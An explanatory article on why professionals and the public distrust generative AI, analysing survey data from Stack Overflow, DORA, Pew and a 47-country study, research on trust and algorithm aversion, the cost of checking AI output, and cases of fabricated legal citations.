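# Distrust of generative AI among professionals and the public, and what is done to build trust

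## What does it mean to trust or distrust an AI tool, and how do surveys measure it?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. It reached a mass public with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few years it had become common in many kinds of work. Many people who use it at work doubt its output, and some professions object to it altogether. Employers, professional bodies and AI companies have responded with openness about their systems, labels on AI-assisted work, rules for responsible use, training and outside checks. Whether these measures build trust depends on how trust is defined, and surveys define it differently.

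Programmers took up AI tools early, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed tens of thousands of them about AI every year since 2023. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output. These figures are compatible because people can use a tool without trusting it.

### Trust, reliance and use

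A programmer might ask an AI coding assistant for code every morning and read every line before keeping any of it. She has fully adopted the tool, whether one measures *adoption* as ever having used AI, how often she uses it, or the share of her work it supports. *Reliance* means acting on the output, whatever she says about trusting it. She relies on the assistant only partly, because she keeps the code that passes her check and rewrites the rest. *Trust* is the willingness to rely on something and accept the risk of being let down, because one expects it to perform well. She accepts little of that risk, since her checking removes most of it.

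Her *acceptance* of AI is also separate, and means approval of a use, including use by other people. She might welcome AI in a colleague's test scripts but object to it in the code that handles customers' payments. *Trustworthiness* is the set of qualities in the tool and its maker that would justify trust, so her opinion and habits can't settle whether the assistant is trustworthy. Her line-by-line reading wastes part of the morning if the assistant is very reliable, but keeps the product working if it is poor.

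Many programmers seem to work roughly as she does. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. They mostly use them to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%), while only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. In a smaller survey described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), lack of trust in the results was the top barrier to learning with AI, even among daily users (38%) as well as weekly users (47%).

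The usual account of trustworthiness comes from management research and was originally about people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They traced this willingness to three perceived qualities of the other party: ability (competence in the relevant domain), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond the other party's own profit) and integrity (adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable). They distinguished trust both from these perceptions and from the risk a person then actually takes.

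Ability applies easily to software, since code either works or fails, but benevolence and integrity fit the company behind the tool better than the tool. In the 2025 survey, 87% of respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human intervention, and 81% had concerns about the security and privacy of their data. The first concern is about ability, while the second is at least partly about whether a company will handle other people's data properly, which better code would not resolve. A survey question about trust in accuracy, like the one Stack Overflow asked until 2025, does not measure that second concern.

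In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on people working with automated systems, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for *calibrated trust*, which matches what the system can do, rather than simply more trust. Too much trust invites over-reliance, and too little leaves a useful system unused. They added two requirements: resolution, the degree to which a person's trust varies with the system's capability, and specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

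A person's trust in an AI tool can be right on average but wrong for each kind of task. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of simple functions right and 50% of difficult ones, and a programmer meets equal numbers of each. If she expects 70% of both to be right, she will check the simple functions too much and the difficult ones too little. Researchers cannot use a single survey answer about "AI tools" to distinguish her from a colleague who knows exactly where the assistant fails. It also matters which version people are judging, because companies often replace the underlying models, and an opinion formed on last year's version may be out of date.

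### Algorithm aversion

The idea that people may trust machines less than they should is older than generative AI. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, participants forecast how well business-school students would perform and could earn money for accuracy. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Others saw a human's forecasts, or both, or neither. All then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts chose the model less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

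In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts before using them. These participants were far more likely to choose the model, even when they could make only small changes, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

Later experiments suggested that the aversion was less general. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann, in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), found that people were more reluctant to rely on algorithms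 for tasks that seemed subjective. Whether people rely on an algorithm therefore depends on the task, what the alternative is, whether they have seen the algorithm fail, and how much say they keep.

None of these studies used generative AI, and forecasting is very different from writing code. Still, a programmer with a coding assistant combines the conditions of the 2015 and 2018 experiments. She regularly sees the tool make mistakes, which should lower her confidence in it, and she can change anything it produces, which should make her willing to use it anyway. She could therefore be expected to use the tool heavily while reporting little trust in it. The experiments also had an advantage over most surveys of AI at work, because participants made a choice that could cost them money, so researchers could observe reliance instead of inferring it from opinions.

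### The Stack Overflow survey

Stack Overflow has changed its trust question, the answer options and, it seems, the group of people who answer it, so the yearly figures measure different things and do not form a single trend.

| Year | Object of the trust question | Answers on offer | Who answered | Trust | Distrust | Favourable to AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Accuracy of AI tools | Degrees of trust and distrust | People using AI or planning to | 42% | No total given | 77% |
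| 2024 | Accuracy of output | Degrees of trust and distrust, plus a neutral answer | Apparently current users only | 43% | 30% | 72% |
| 2025 | Accuracy of output | Degrees of trust and distrust | Users and non-users | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 | Output of AI tools or agents | Statements about when one trusts it | Apparently few non-users | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 62% |

People cite three different trust figures for 2025 alone. The 33% figure combines respondents who highly trusted the accuracy of AI output (3.1%) with those who somewhat trusted it (29.6%). The 46% figure combines the two distrust answers (26.1% and 19.6%). The remaining 21.6% were presumably neutral, as 26.6% had been the year before.

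The 29% figure comes from Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which reported that trust fell "from 40%" to 29%. Both numbers match the share who answered "somewhat trust", 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025, with the decimals cut off. They apparently leave out the people who trusted AI most. Waters's *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* gives the 29% and the 33% in consecutive paragraphs without reconciling them.

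Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the third figure, 31%, as the previous year's level of trust, but no total for 2025 matches it. Trust among developers with more than ten years' experience was 31.1% in 2025, so someone may have mistaken that subgroup's figure for the total. The figure may instead be the level of distrust in 2024, which Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives as 31%. Figures have been quoted loosely since the start of the series. Stack Overflow's *Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools* (2023) puts trust in AI's accuracy at 48% in its headline and 42% in its text. Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) supports the 42%, with 3% of respondents highly trusting and 39% somewhat trusting.

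A more serious problem with the widely reported fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 is that the respondents differed, although the question was worded identically in both years. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 61.8% of 60,907 people, or about 37,600, said they currently used AI tools, and 37,302 people answered the trust question. It looks very much as though only users saw it. In 2025, 33,244 people answered the trust question, almost as many as the 33,662 who answered the question on use, and 21.5% of that larger group did not use AI.

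Including non-users in the 2025 results could account for nearly all of the fall in trust. Users made up 78.5% of respondents that year. If every non-user distrusted AI's accuracy, then 42% of users trusted it (32.7 divided by 78.5) and 31% distrusted it (45.7 minus 21.5, divided by 78.5), compared with 43% and 30% in 2024. That assumption is extreme, since some non-users must have been neutral or even trusting, so opinion among users probably did worsen. But if non-users were no more trusting than users, between 33% and 42% of users trusted AI in 2025. The published totals cannot narrow that range. Stack Overflow releases the individual answers, so researchers can compare users in the two years directly.

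Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) offers two other explanations. It attributes the cooler mood to the novelty wearing off as people gained experience. It also attributes part of the shift in trust among people learning to code to a neutral answer introduced in 2025. The second explanation cannot be right, because the 2024 results already include a neutral answer. The first may well be right, but a change in who answered the survey would produce the same pattern even if nobody had lost confidence.

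In 2026 Stack Overflow rewrote its trust question, dropping the word "accuracy", adding AI agents, and replacing the degrees of trust and distrust with statements about when respondents trust the output. Of 14,304 respondents, 48.0% said they trust it when they can easily verify it. Another 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and a further 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks. While 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions, 12.3% do not trust it for most work tasks. The remaining 0.5% were unsure or did not use AI tools.

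Stack Overflow added the first four answers together and reported that more than 87% had "some level of trust", which it called "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the programmer who reads every line might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025, after experience of code that was almost right, and still have joined the 87% in 2026 without changing her opinion or habits, because the statement about easy verification describes her exactly. The new list has no neutral answer and only one that expresses distrust, so people who used to choose neutral or distrustful answers now mostly choose statements that begin "I trust it".

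The most popular of those statements describes reliance after checking, which is hardly trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, since their kind of trust does not depend on being able to monitor the other party. Stack Overflow would have reported 23% if it had counted only people who trust AI for many tasks, with or without important decisions, and 7% if it had counted only those whose trust extends to important decisions. All three totals come from the same answers. The new question is arguably better because it measures when people trust AI and so gets closer to calibration, but its results cannot continue the old series.

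The group of people who answered also changed again. Fewer than half of the 30,903 participants in 2026 answered the trust question, compared with two thirds the year before. Only 74 chose the answer for people who were unsure or did not use AI, although some non-users may have ticked the statement of distrust instead. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) records that the survey also changed its question about use and its definition of a professional developer that year. It also notes that respondents select themselves, and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to take part because the company recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. No edition of the survey is therefore a random sample of programmers.

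DORA, a research programme on software delivery, asks respondents in its *Survey Questions* how much they trusted the quality of AI-generated code, on a scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". The scale has no answers for distrust, so a wary programmer who ticks "a little" would count as having some trust. In another set of *Survey Questions*, DORA asks how much effort people put into evaluating an AI's response for accuracy. The answers are still self-reported, but they describe what people do, and would distinguish a programmer who reads every line from one who pastes the code in unread.

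Stack Overflow's question about attitude gives a partial check on the supposed jump in trust. The share favourable to using AI tools fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, then rose to 62% in 2026. However, this question also changed somewhat. The wording was identical in 2024 and 2025, but the number of answers suggests that only people who used AI or planned to answered in 2024, whereas nearly everyone did in 2025. If none of the 16.2% who had no plans to use AI were favourable in 2025, the share among the rest was 71%, almost the same as the year before. In 2026 Stack Overflow also relabelled the second answer from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable". That may have led some plainly favourable people to choose "very favorable", which rose from 22.9% to 31.6%.

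The combined share of the two favourable answers is less sensitive to that relabelling, and it rose by about two points while the published trust figure nearly tripled. Unfavourable answers also rose, from 20.4% to 21.5%. People can like a tool and still doubt it, so the two measures need not move together. But if most programmers had come to trust AI within a year, their feelings about using it would probably show some sign of the change.

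## How widespread is the distrust, and what goes with it?

Stack Overflow's yearly figures are not enough to determine whether distrust is growing, and they cover only programmers. Pollsters have questioned the general public more consistently, but their questions are usually about AI as a whole, and some measure worry or hope rather than trust.

### Concern among American adults

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026 from a panel that represents the adult population. It has asked the question every year since 2021. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited.

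| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost the whole rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the total went up by 14 points and every age group rose by between 13 and 16. A yearly poll cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's spread, the obvious explanation, from that of the wave of news coverage and public warnings about AI that came at the same time.

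The total has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, largely because opposite changes in two age groups offset each other. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The other two groups changed by three points or less. Each age group is much smaller than the full sample, so a change of a few points in one year could be chance. But concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell in each of the three years, and concern among the under-30s rose by eight points in each of the last two. The over-65s were 19 points more concerned than the under-30s in 2023, and that gap had narrowed to four points by 2026.

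People can, however, be concerned about AI without distrusting it. A graphic designer may worry because she believes AI is good enough to take over her commissions. In the June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among the under-30s, the share rose from 61% to 73%, which fits their growing concern. But fear for jobs cannot explain all of the changes in concern, because the share also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, from 69% to 72%, while their concern about AI in daily life fell by nine points.

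Americans are also more likely to expect AI to harm society than to benefit it over the next two decades. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 16% thought its effect on society would be positive and 40% negative. Another 31% expected positive and negative effects equally, and 13% were unsure. Respondents were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

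Many of these people use the technology. In that survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily. In 2024, 33% used chatbots, though the question was slightly different. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), but those under 30 were the most likely to expect harm to society (48%, against 37% of people aged 50 and over). Thirty per cent of all adults, or about six in ten users, said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt it.

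Most of the complaints that Pew Research Center recorded were about how AI is developed, used and regulated rather than how well chatbots answer questions. 71% of adults thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, people doubted the benevolence and integrity of the institutions behind AI, as well as the government's ability to control it.

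Such doubts depend partly on politics. The share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Doubts about government regulation changed more, falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Between those years, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. That is a more likely cause of the divergence than anything in the products, since supporters of both parties could use the same chatbots.

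### Willingness to trust in 47 countries

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked 48,340 people in 47 countries directly about trust. They ran the survey online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with at least 1,001 people in each country. The researchers are from the University of Melbourne, which funded the work along with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They defined trust much as Mayer and colleagues did, and asked about two ways of showing it: relying on an AI system's output and giving the system personal data.

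The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The report's headline figure of 54% who are "wary" combines the last two groups, so about a third of the wary had chosen the middle of the scale. The share willing to trust was 44% for generative AI. It was lowest for AI in hiring and promotion, at 42%, and highest for healthcare AI, at 52%. The researchers suggest that healthcare AI ranked highest because people see a direct benefit in better diagnosis and generally trust doctors. Respondents had read that doctors used the system to inform their decisions, so some may have been expressing trust in the doctor.

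More people considered AI trustworthy (58%) than were willing to trust it. More had faith in its technical ability, such as the accuracy of its output (65%), than thought it safe, secure and ethically sound (52%). This gap appeared in every country. In Finland, half of the respondents thought AI systems provided a helpful service and a third thought them safe and secure to use. In Egypt, the shares were 83% and 72%.

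Acceptance was higher again. When asked how far they accepted or approved of the use of AI, 33% of respondents gave one of the two highest answers and 39% chose "moderately". The researchers add these together and report that 72% accept it. While 66% said that they used AI tools regularly, this included people who used them only every few months, and 38% used them weekly or daily. The finding that most people use and accept AI without trusting it therefore depends on counting moderate acceptance as acceptance and occasional use as use, but not counting neutral answers as trust.

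Trust varied much more between countries than between kinds of AI. In advanced economies 39% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 57% in emerging economies, and national figures ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. People in emerging economies also reported more AI use, training and benefits. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers them relatively more, for example by improving health services where doctors are scarce.

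Part of the gap may come from who took part. The samples matched national populations fairly well on age, sex and region, but those from emerging economies included too many people with degrees. In India, 87% of respondents had a university education. The differences between countries persisted when the researchers controlled for age and education, but that control is limited because so few Indian respondents lacked a degree. The online survey also left out anyone without internet access. The answers from India and Nigeria are therefore best read as the views of educated people with internet access.

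People in some countries may also agree more readily with survey statements, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It should raise the figures for worry as well as those for trust, benefits and training, yet fewer people were worried about AI in emerging economies (56%) than in advanced ones (64%).

Within countries, people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes, and people with some training in AI were almost twice as likely to trust it as those without. Men and women did not differ. Younger adults trusted AI more than people aged 55 and over, but this may no longer hold in the United States. The researchers collected their data in late 2024 and early 2025, when Americans under 30 were still the least concerned age group in Pew's series. By 2026, young Americans had become much more alarmed.

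Trust had fallen since the previous survey, which the same team ran in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In the 17 countries covered both times, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who considered it trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Worry rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the countries, most of all in Japan, from 43% to 21%. Over the same period, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

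The team did not ask about generative AI in 2022, so the comparison covers only AI in general, in healthcare, and in hiring and promotion. The fall is harder to interpret because people asked about "AI in general" may have thought of film recommendations or self-driving cars in 2022 and of a chatbot in 2024. Their answers could have changed even if their views of any particular system had not.

Gillespie and colleagues think trust fell because people had used AI more and learned its limits. Yet within the 2024 survey, people who used AI more also trusted it more, with a correlation of .48 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Both could be true if people who trust AI are more likely to start using it, then become somewhat more sceptical with experience. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, but this team drew a new sample each time.

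### What predicts trust

Gillespie and colleagues also modelled why some people trust AI more than others. They used structural equation modelling, which combines the answers to related questions into a score for each concept and estimates the relationships between the scores at once. Their model predicts a person's trust from four other scores, then predicts acceptance from trust and the same four scores. The trust score includes willingness to trust AI and the belief that AI is trustworthy.

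Institutions have by far the largest coefficient, .62. This score combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with confidence that governments, technology companies, other businesses, universities and health institutions will develop and use AI in the public's interest. Suppose two people expect the same benefits from AI, know as much about it and see the same risks, but one has more confidence in institutions by one standard deviation, a usual measure of how widely scores are spread. The model predicts that her trust in AI will be higher by .62 of a standard deviation. (This reading assumes that the coefficients are standardised, as they must be for comparing their sizes to make sense.)

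Expected benefits have the next largest coefficient, .23. People who think that AI will save time, improve decisions or make services easier to reach are more likely to trust it. Knowledge has a coefficient of .11. It covers training, the feeling of understanding AI, confidence in using it, and knowing that common technologies such as social media contain it. The coefficient is small given how much more people with training trust AI than people without it. But trained people also expect more benefits, and training is more common among people with high incomes (70% had some) than among those with low incomes (18%). Among people who are alike in other respects, knowledge is associated with only slightly more trust.

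Perceived risks have the smallest coefficient, −.08, so people who are more concerned about AI's risks trust it only slightly less. The researchers think this helps explain why people use AI despite their fears. The coefficient may also be small because around four in five respondents were concerned about negative outcomes, and such a common worry is of little use in predicting who trusts AI.

Trust in turn predicts acceptance (coefficient .43), and each of the four scores also predicts acceptance directly. The total for institutions is about .44, made up of .17 directly and .62 × .43 through trust. The totals are .32 for expected benefits, .17 for knowledge and −.08 for risks. The gap between institutions and benefits is therefore much smaller when predicting whether people approve of AI than when predicting whether they trust it. Someone can approve of a tool because it is useful and still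 be reluctant to rely on it.

According to the researchers, the model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of opinions. One reason may be that each person gave all their answers in a single questionnaire at one sitting. People who are in a good mood, or who favor the upper end of a scale, will tend to rate AI, companies and laws all more highly. The scores then correlate even if the opinions are largely unrelated. The team had found similar results with an earlier version of the model, but repeating much the same questionnaire would reproduce this problem.

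The institutional score may also overlap with the trust in AI it is supposed to predict. One of its questions is how much confidence people have in big technology companies, such as OpenAI, to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. For people who answered about generative AI, this is almost the same as asking whether they trust ChatGPT, so part of the .62 probably comes from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

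People's views on AI law also seem to reflect a general attitude more than knowledge of the rules. Some 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their country, yet 43% thought the current ones were adequate, so more than half of those who were satisfied did not know of any. Satisfaction also rose with income, from 28% of low earners to 69% of high earners. People who are doing well may be inclined to think well of laws, companies and new technology in general. If so, better laws would not necessarily raise trust in AI.

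Trust in AI could also be a cause of confidence in institutions rather than a result of it. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable for a year may conclude that its maker is responsible and that the law is working. The study's appendix warns against inferring causes from these data, although the main text refers to "drivers" and the "influence" of institutions. A statistical model with the causal direction reversed might fit the same answers just as well.

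The study's comparison over time gives a rough check on this explanation. Between 2022 and 2024 the average rating of whether laws and regulations were adequate stayed at 4.0 on a seven-point scale while trust fell clearly, so this part of the institutional score cannot explain the fall. The explanation could still hold if confidence in companies and governments dropped over the same period. But worry rose sharply as trust fell, even though perceived risk hardly matters in the model. The factors that distinguish trusting people from distrustful ones in a given year may be quite different from those that make a whole population more distrustful.

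The survey also asked what would make people "more willing to trust" an AI system, and on average 83% agreed with the proposals. These included a right to keep one's data out of the system (86%), monitoring of accuracy and reliability (84%), human power to correct or override the output (84%), clear accountability (82%) and assurance by an independent third party (74%). In the 17 countries with earlier data, average agreement rose from 72% to 80%.

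These answers show what people approve of, but they are weak evidence about what would change their minds. Monitoring a system's accuracy seems unlikely to make anyone trust it less. Support was also almost equal for very different measures, so respondents may have been endorsing the general idea of precautions. A person who would be "more willing" may still not be willing enough to rely on the system. Still, independent assurance had the least support, even though it is meant to spare people from having to take a company's word.

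### Developers, physicians and other workers

Surveys of particular professions ask about tools people use in their own work, so the answers should depend less on general feelings about technology. The longest-running evidence is on software developers. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) reports that 90% of nearly 5,000 technology professionals used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. Global Finance's *Developers On AI* quotes the full breakdown from Google, which runs the DORA programme: 4% trusted AI a great deal, 20% a lot, 23% a little and 7% not at all. The remaining 46% or so trusted it "somewhat".

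A year earlier, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, 39.2% of about 3,000 respondents had little or no trust. So distrust fell nine points in DORA's survey in the same year it rose about 15 points in Stack Overflow's. Including non-users could explain much of the rise in Stack Overflow's figure, and the fall in DORA's could have similar explanations.

The two DORA surveys don't establish whether developers' trust in AI rose or fell in the year between them, because the wording of the question changed and more respondents were using AI. What appears to be the earlier questionnaire asked about trust in the quality of "AI-generated code", while a later version asked about "AI-generated output at work". Developers also use AI to summarise documents and draft messages, and may trust it more for those tasks. Non-users fell from 24% of respondents to 10%, so if some of them had answered "not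 at all" in 2024, the distrust figure would have fallen simply because there were fewer of them. That effect may be small, since the earlier questionnaire let people answer "I don't know or NA".

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that complete trust in AI would be wrong, and pointed out that software releases were becoming less stable. Harvey and DeBellis reported that in the 2025 survey, greater use of AI was still associated with less stable releases. This is only a correlation across teams, but it suggests that some of the distrust was deserved.

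Use has grown even faster among doctors in the United States. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. According to the AMA (2026), over 80% used AI professionally, twice the share in 2023, for an average of 2.3 purposes each. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* (2026) gives the shares as 38% and 81% but describes them as "awareness or use". If that description is right, the figures overstate how many doctors use AI.

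The doctors' reservations were more about the consequences of using AI at all than about wrong answers. DOTmed reported that 40% had mixed views, citing risks to privacy and to the relationship with patients, and that nearly nine in ten were concerned that doctors might lose skills. More accurate software would not remove that last concern and could make it worse, because doctors have less reason to practise a skill that a machine performs well. In Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026), 85% of physicians wanted a say in whether their practice adopted AI. Of the regulatory measures that could increase their trust, clear rules on liability were the top priority. A doctor who finds a tool accurate may still hesitate to rely on it if she does not know who will be held responsible for its mistakes.

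The table sets these surveys beside the results for workers of all occupations in the Melbourne and KPMG study.

| Group | Date | Sample | Use of AI at work | Trust, or the nearest measure | What the question concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software professionals | 2024 | About 3,000 | 76% | 39% had little or no trust | Apparently the quality of AI-generated code |
| Software professionals | 2025 | Nearly 5,000 | 90% | 30% had little or no trust; 24% had a lot or a great deal | Apparently the quality of AI-generated output at work |
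| US physicians | Early 2026 | 1,692 | 81%, possibly including mere awareness | 40% had mixed views | General views of AI |
| Workers of all kinds, 47 countries | Late 2024 to early 2025 | 32,352 | 58% at least every few months | 53% were willing to trust it | Relying on AI output, or sharing data with AI, for work |

The 24% for developers counts only those who trusted AI a lot or a great deal, while the 53% for workers in general includes people who were only "somewhat" willing to trust it. Including developers who trusted AI "somewhat" raises their share to 70%, so the table does not show that developers trust AI less than other workers. The figure for physicians cannot be ranked with these, because a doctor with mixed views may trust a tool's output completely and dislike what it does to her profession.

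Among workers in general, those who trusted AI more also used it more often, with a correlation of .46. DORA found reliance on AI, trust in it and the habit of turning to it so closely related that its later analysis combines them into a single measure of adoption. Yet few workers who don't use AI give distrust as a reason. Of the 27% of workers who never used AI in their jobs, 58% told Gillespie and colleagues that it was not helpful, required or used for their work, and only 12% said they did not trust it. In a few rich countries, including the United States and Australia, between 15% and 20% gave distrust as a reason.

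Most developers who distrust AI use it anyway. In DORA's 2025 survey, 10% of respondents did not use AI, and 30% of the respondents who answered the trust question had little or no trust in it. Even if every non-user distrusted AI, about two thirds of those who distrusted it would still have been using it.

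## Why do people who use AI tools at work still doubt them?

Most developers who distrust AI use it, so unfamiliarity cannot explain much of their distrust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers named "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). The time it took to debug AI-generated code frustrated 45%. These figures count everyone who had met the problem, however rarely, so they don't show how much of the output was faulty.

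An almost-right answer can do more damage than a plainly wrong one. Suppose a programmer asks an AI tool for code that totals each month's sales. She will notice immediately if the code crashes, but if it runs and leaves out orders placed on the last day of the month, the totals look plausible, and her company may act on them before anyone notices. Because she can't tell in advance which answers contain such errors, she has to check the correct ones too.

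### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes a worker 30 minutes by hand. With AI, she spends 5 minutes getting a draft and 10 minutes checking it, and any error takes another 40 minutes to fix. If one draft in five contains an error, the task takes 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 23 minutes on average, so the tool saves her 7 minutes. If two drafts in five contain an error, the task takes 31 minutes on average, a minute longer than by hand. She breaks even at an error rate of 37.5%.

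Task times vary more than the average suggests. At the 20% error rate, four tasks out of five take 15 minutes each and the other takes 55, almost twice as long as doing it by hand. She saves 35 minutes over the five tasks, but she may well remember the bad one best. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a person.

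The time it takes to check the tool's output matters as much as how often the tool is wrong. In the table, only the checking time in the example changes.

| Time to check a draft | Average time at 20% errors | Average time at 40% errors | Error rate at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 18 minutes | 26 minutes | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 23 minutes | 31 minutes | 37.5% |
| 20 minutes | 33 minutes | 41 minutes | 12.5% |

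A programmer who needs 20 minutes to check the output of an AI tool that is right four times out of five loses time by using it, while a colleague who needs 5 minutes saves 12 minutes per task. This is consistent with the most popular answer to Stack Overflow's 2026 trust question, which was about output that is easy to verify. Storer, DeBellis and colleagues at Google and DORA reported in *Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that developers seemed to trust AI more when working in their preferred programming language, probably because they could better assess and correct the output.

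References to sources also make checking quicker. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 93% of survey respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources, including 52% who called it very important. In the same survey, 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer had come from. Three in four developers in the 2025 survey said they would ask a person for help when they didn't trust an AI's answer, and estimates of what the tool saves can easily omit that person's time.

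She could also skip the check. Checking costs 10 minutes every time, and what it buys is that an error costs 40 minutes to repair instead of whatever it would cost if it slipped through. If *p* is the error rate and *L* is the cost in minutes of an undetected error, checking pays when *p* × (*L* − 40) is greater than 10. At an error rate of 20%, she should check whenever an undetected error would cost more than 90 minutes. At 3%, the threshold is a little over six hours. (This assumes that her check catches every error. A less thorough check is worth less.)

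Someone who knows that a tool is right 97% of the time can reasonably refuse to rely on it unchecked for important work. A programmer with a better tool can stop checking small jobs, but should still check code that handles payments, where a mistake could easily take days to fix.

### Invented court cases and unreliable news answers

The best-known examples of professionals failing to check AI output come from law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real instead of looking them up in a legal database. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

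Lawyers should check every citation an AI tool gives them, even if the tool seldom invents one, because looking up a citation in a legal database takes only a few minutes and missing a false one can cost a lawyer money and damage their reputation. Many people have filed AI-generated citations without checking them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving AI-fabricated material, and by late 2025 it listed several hundred from around the world, many of them brought by people representing themselves. This number can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody counts the filings prepared with AI that contained no invented citations. It could also rise without the tools getting worse, if more people used AI for legal work or judges looked harder for false citations.

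Invented or mistaken references do particular harm because a reader who sees a citation may assume that the claim has support and not check it. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

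So the 45% is much higher than the share of answers that were badly wrong. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism. They tested the assistants in the spring of 2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind those answers. But people who formed an opinion of AI from such answers may not have revised it.

### Better models are still unevenly reliable

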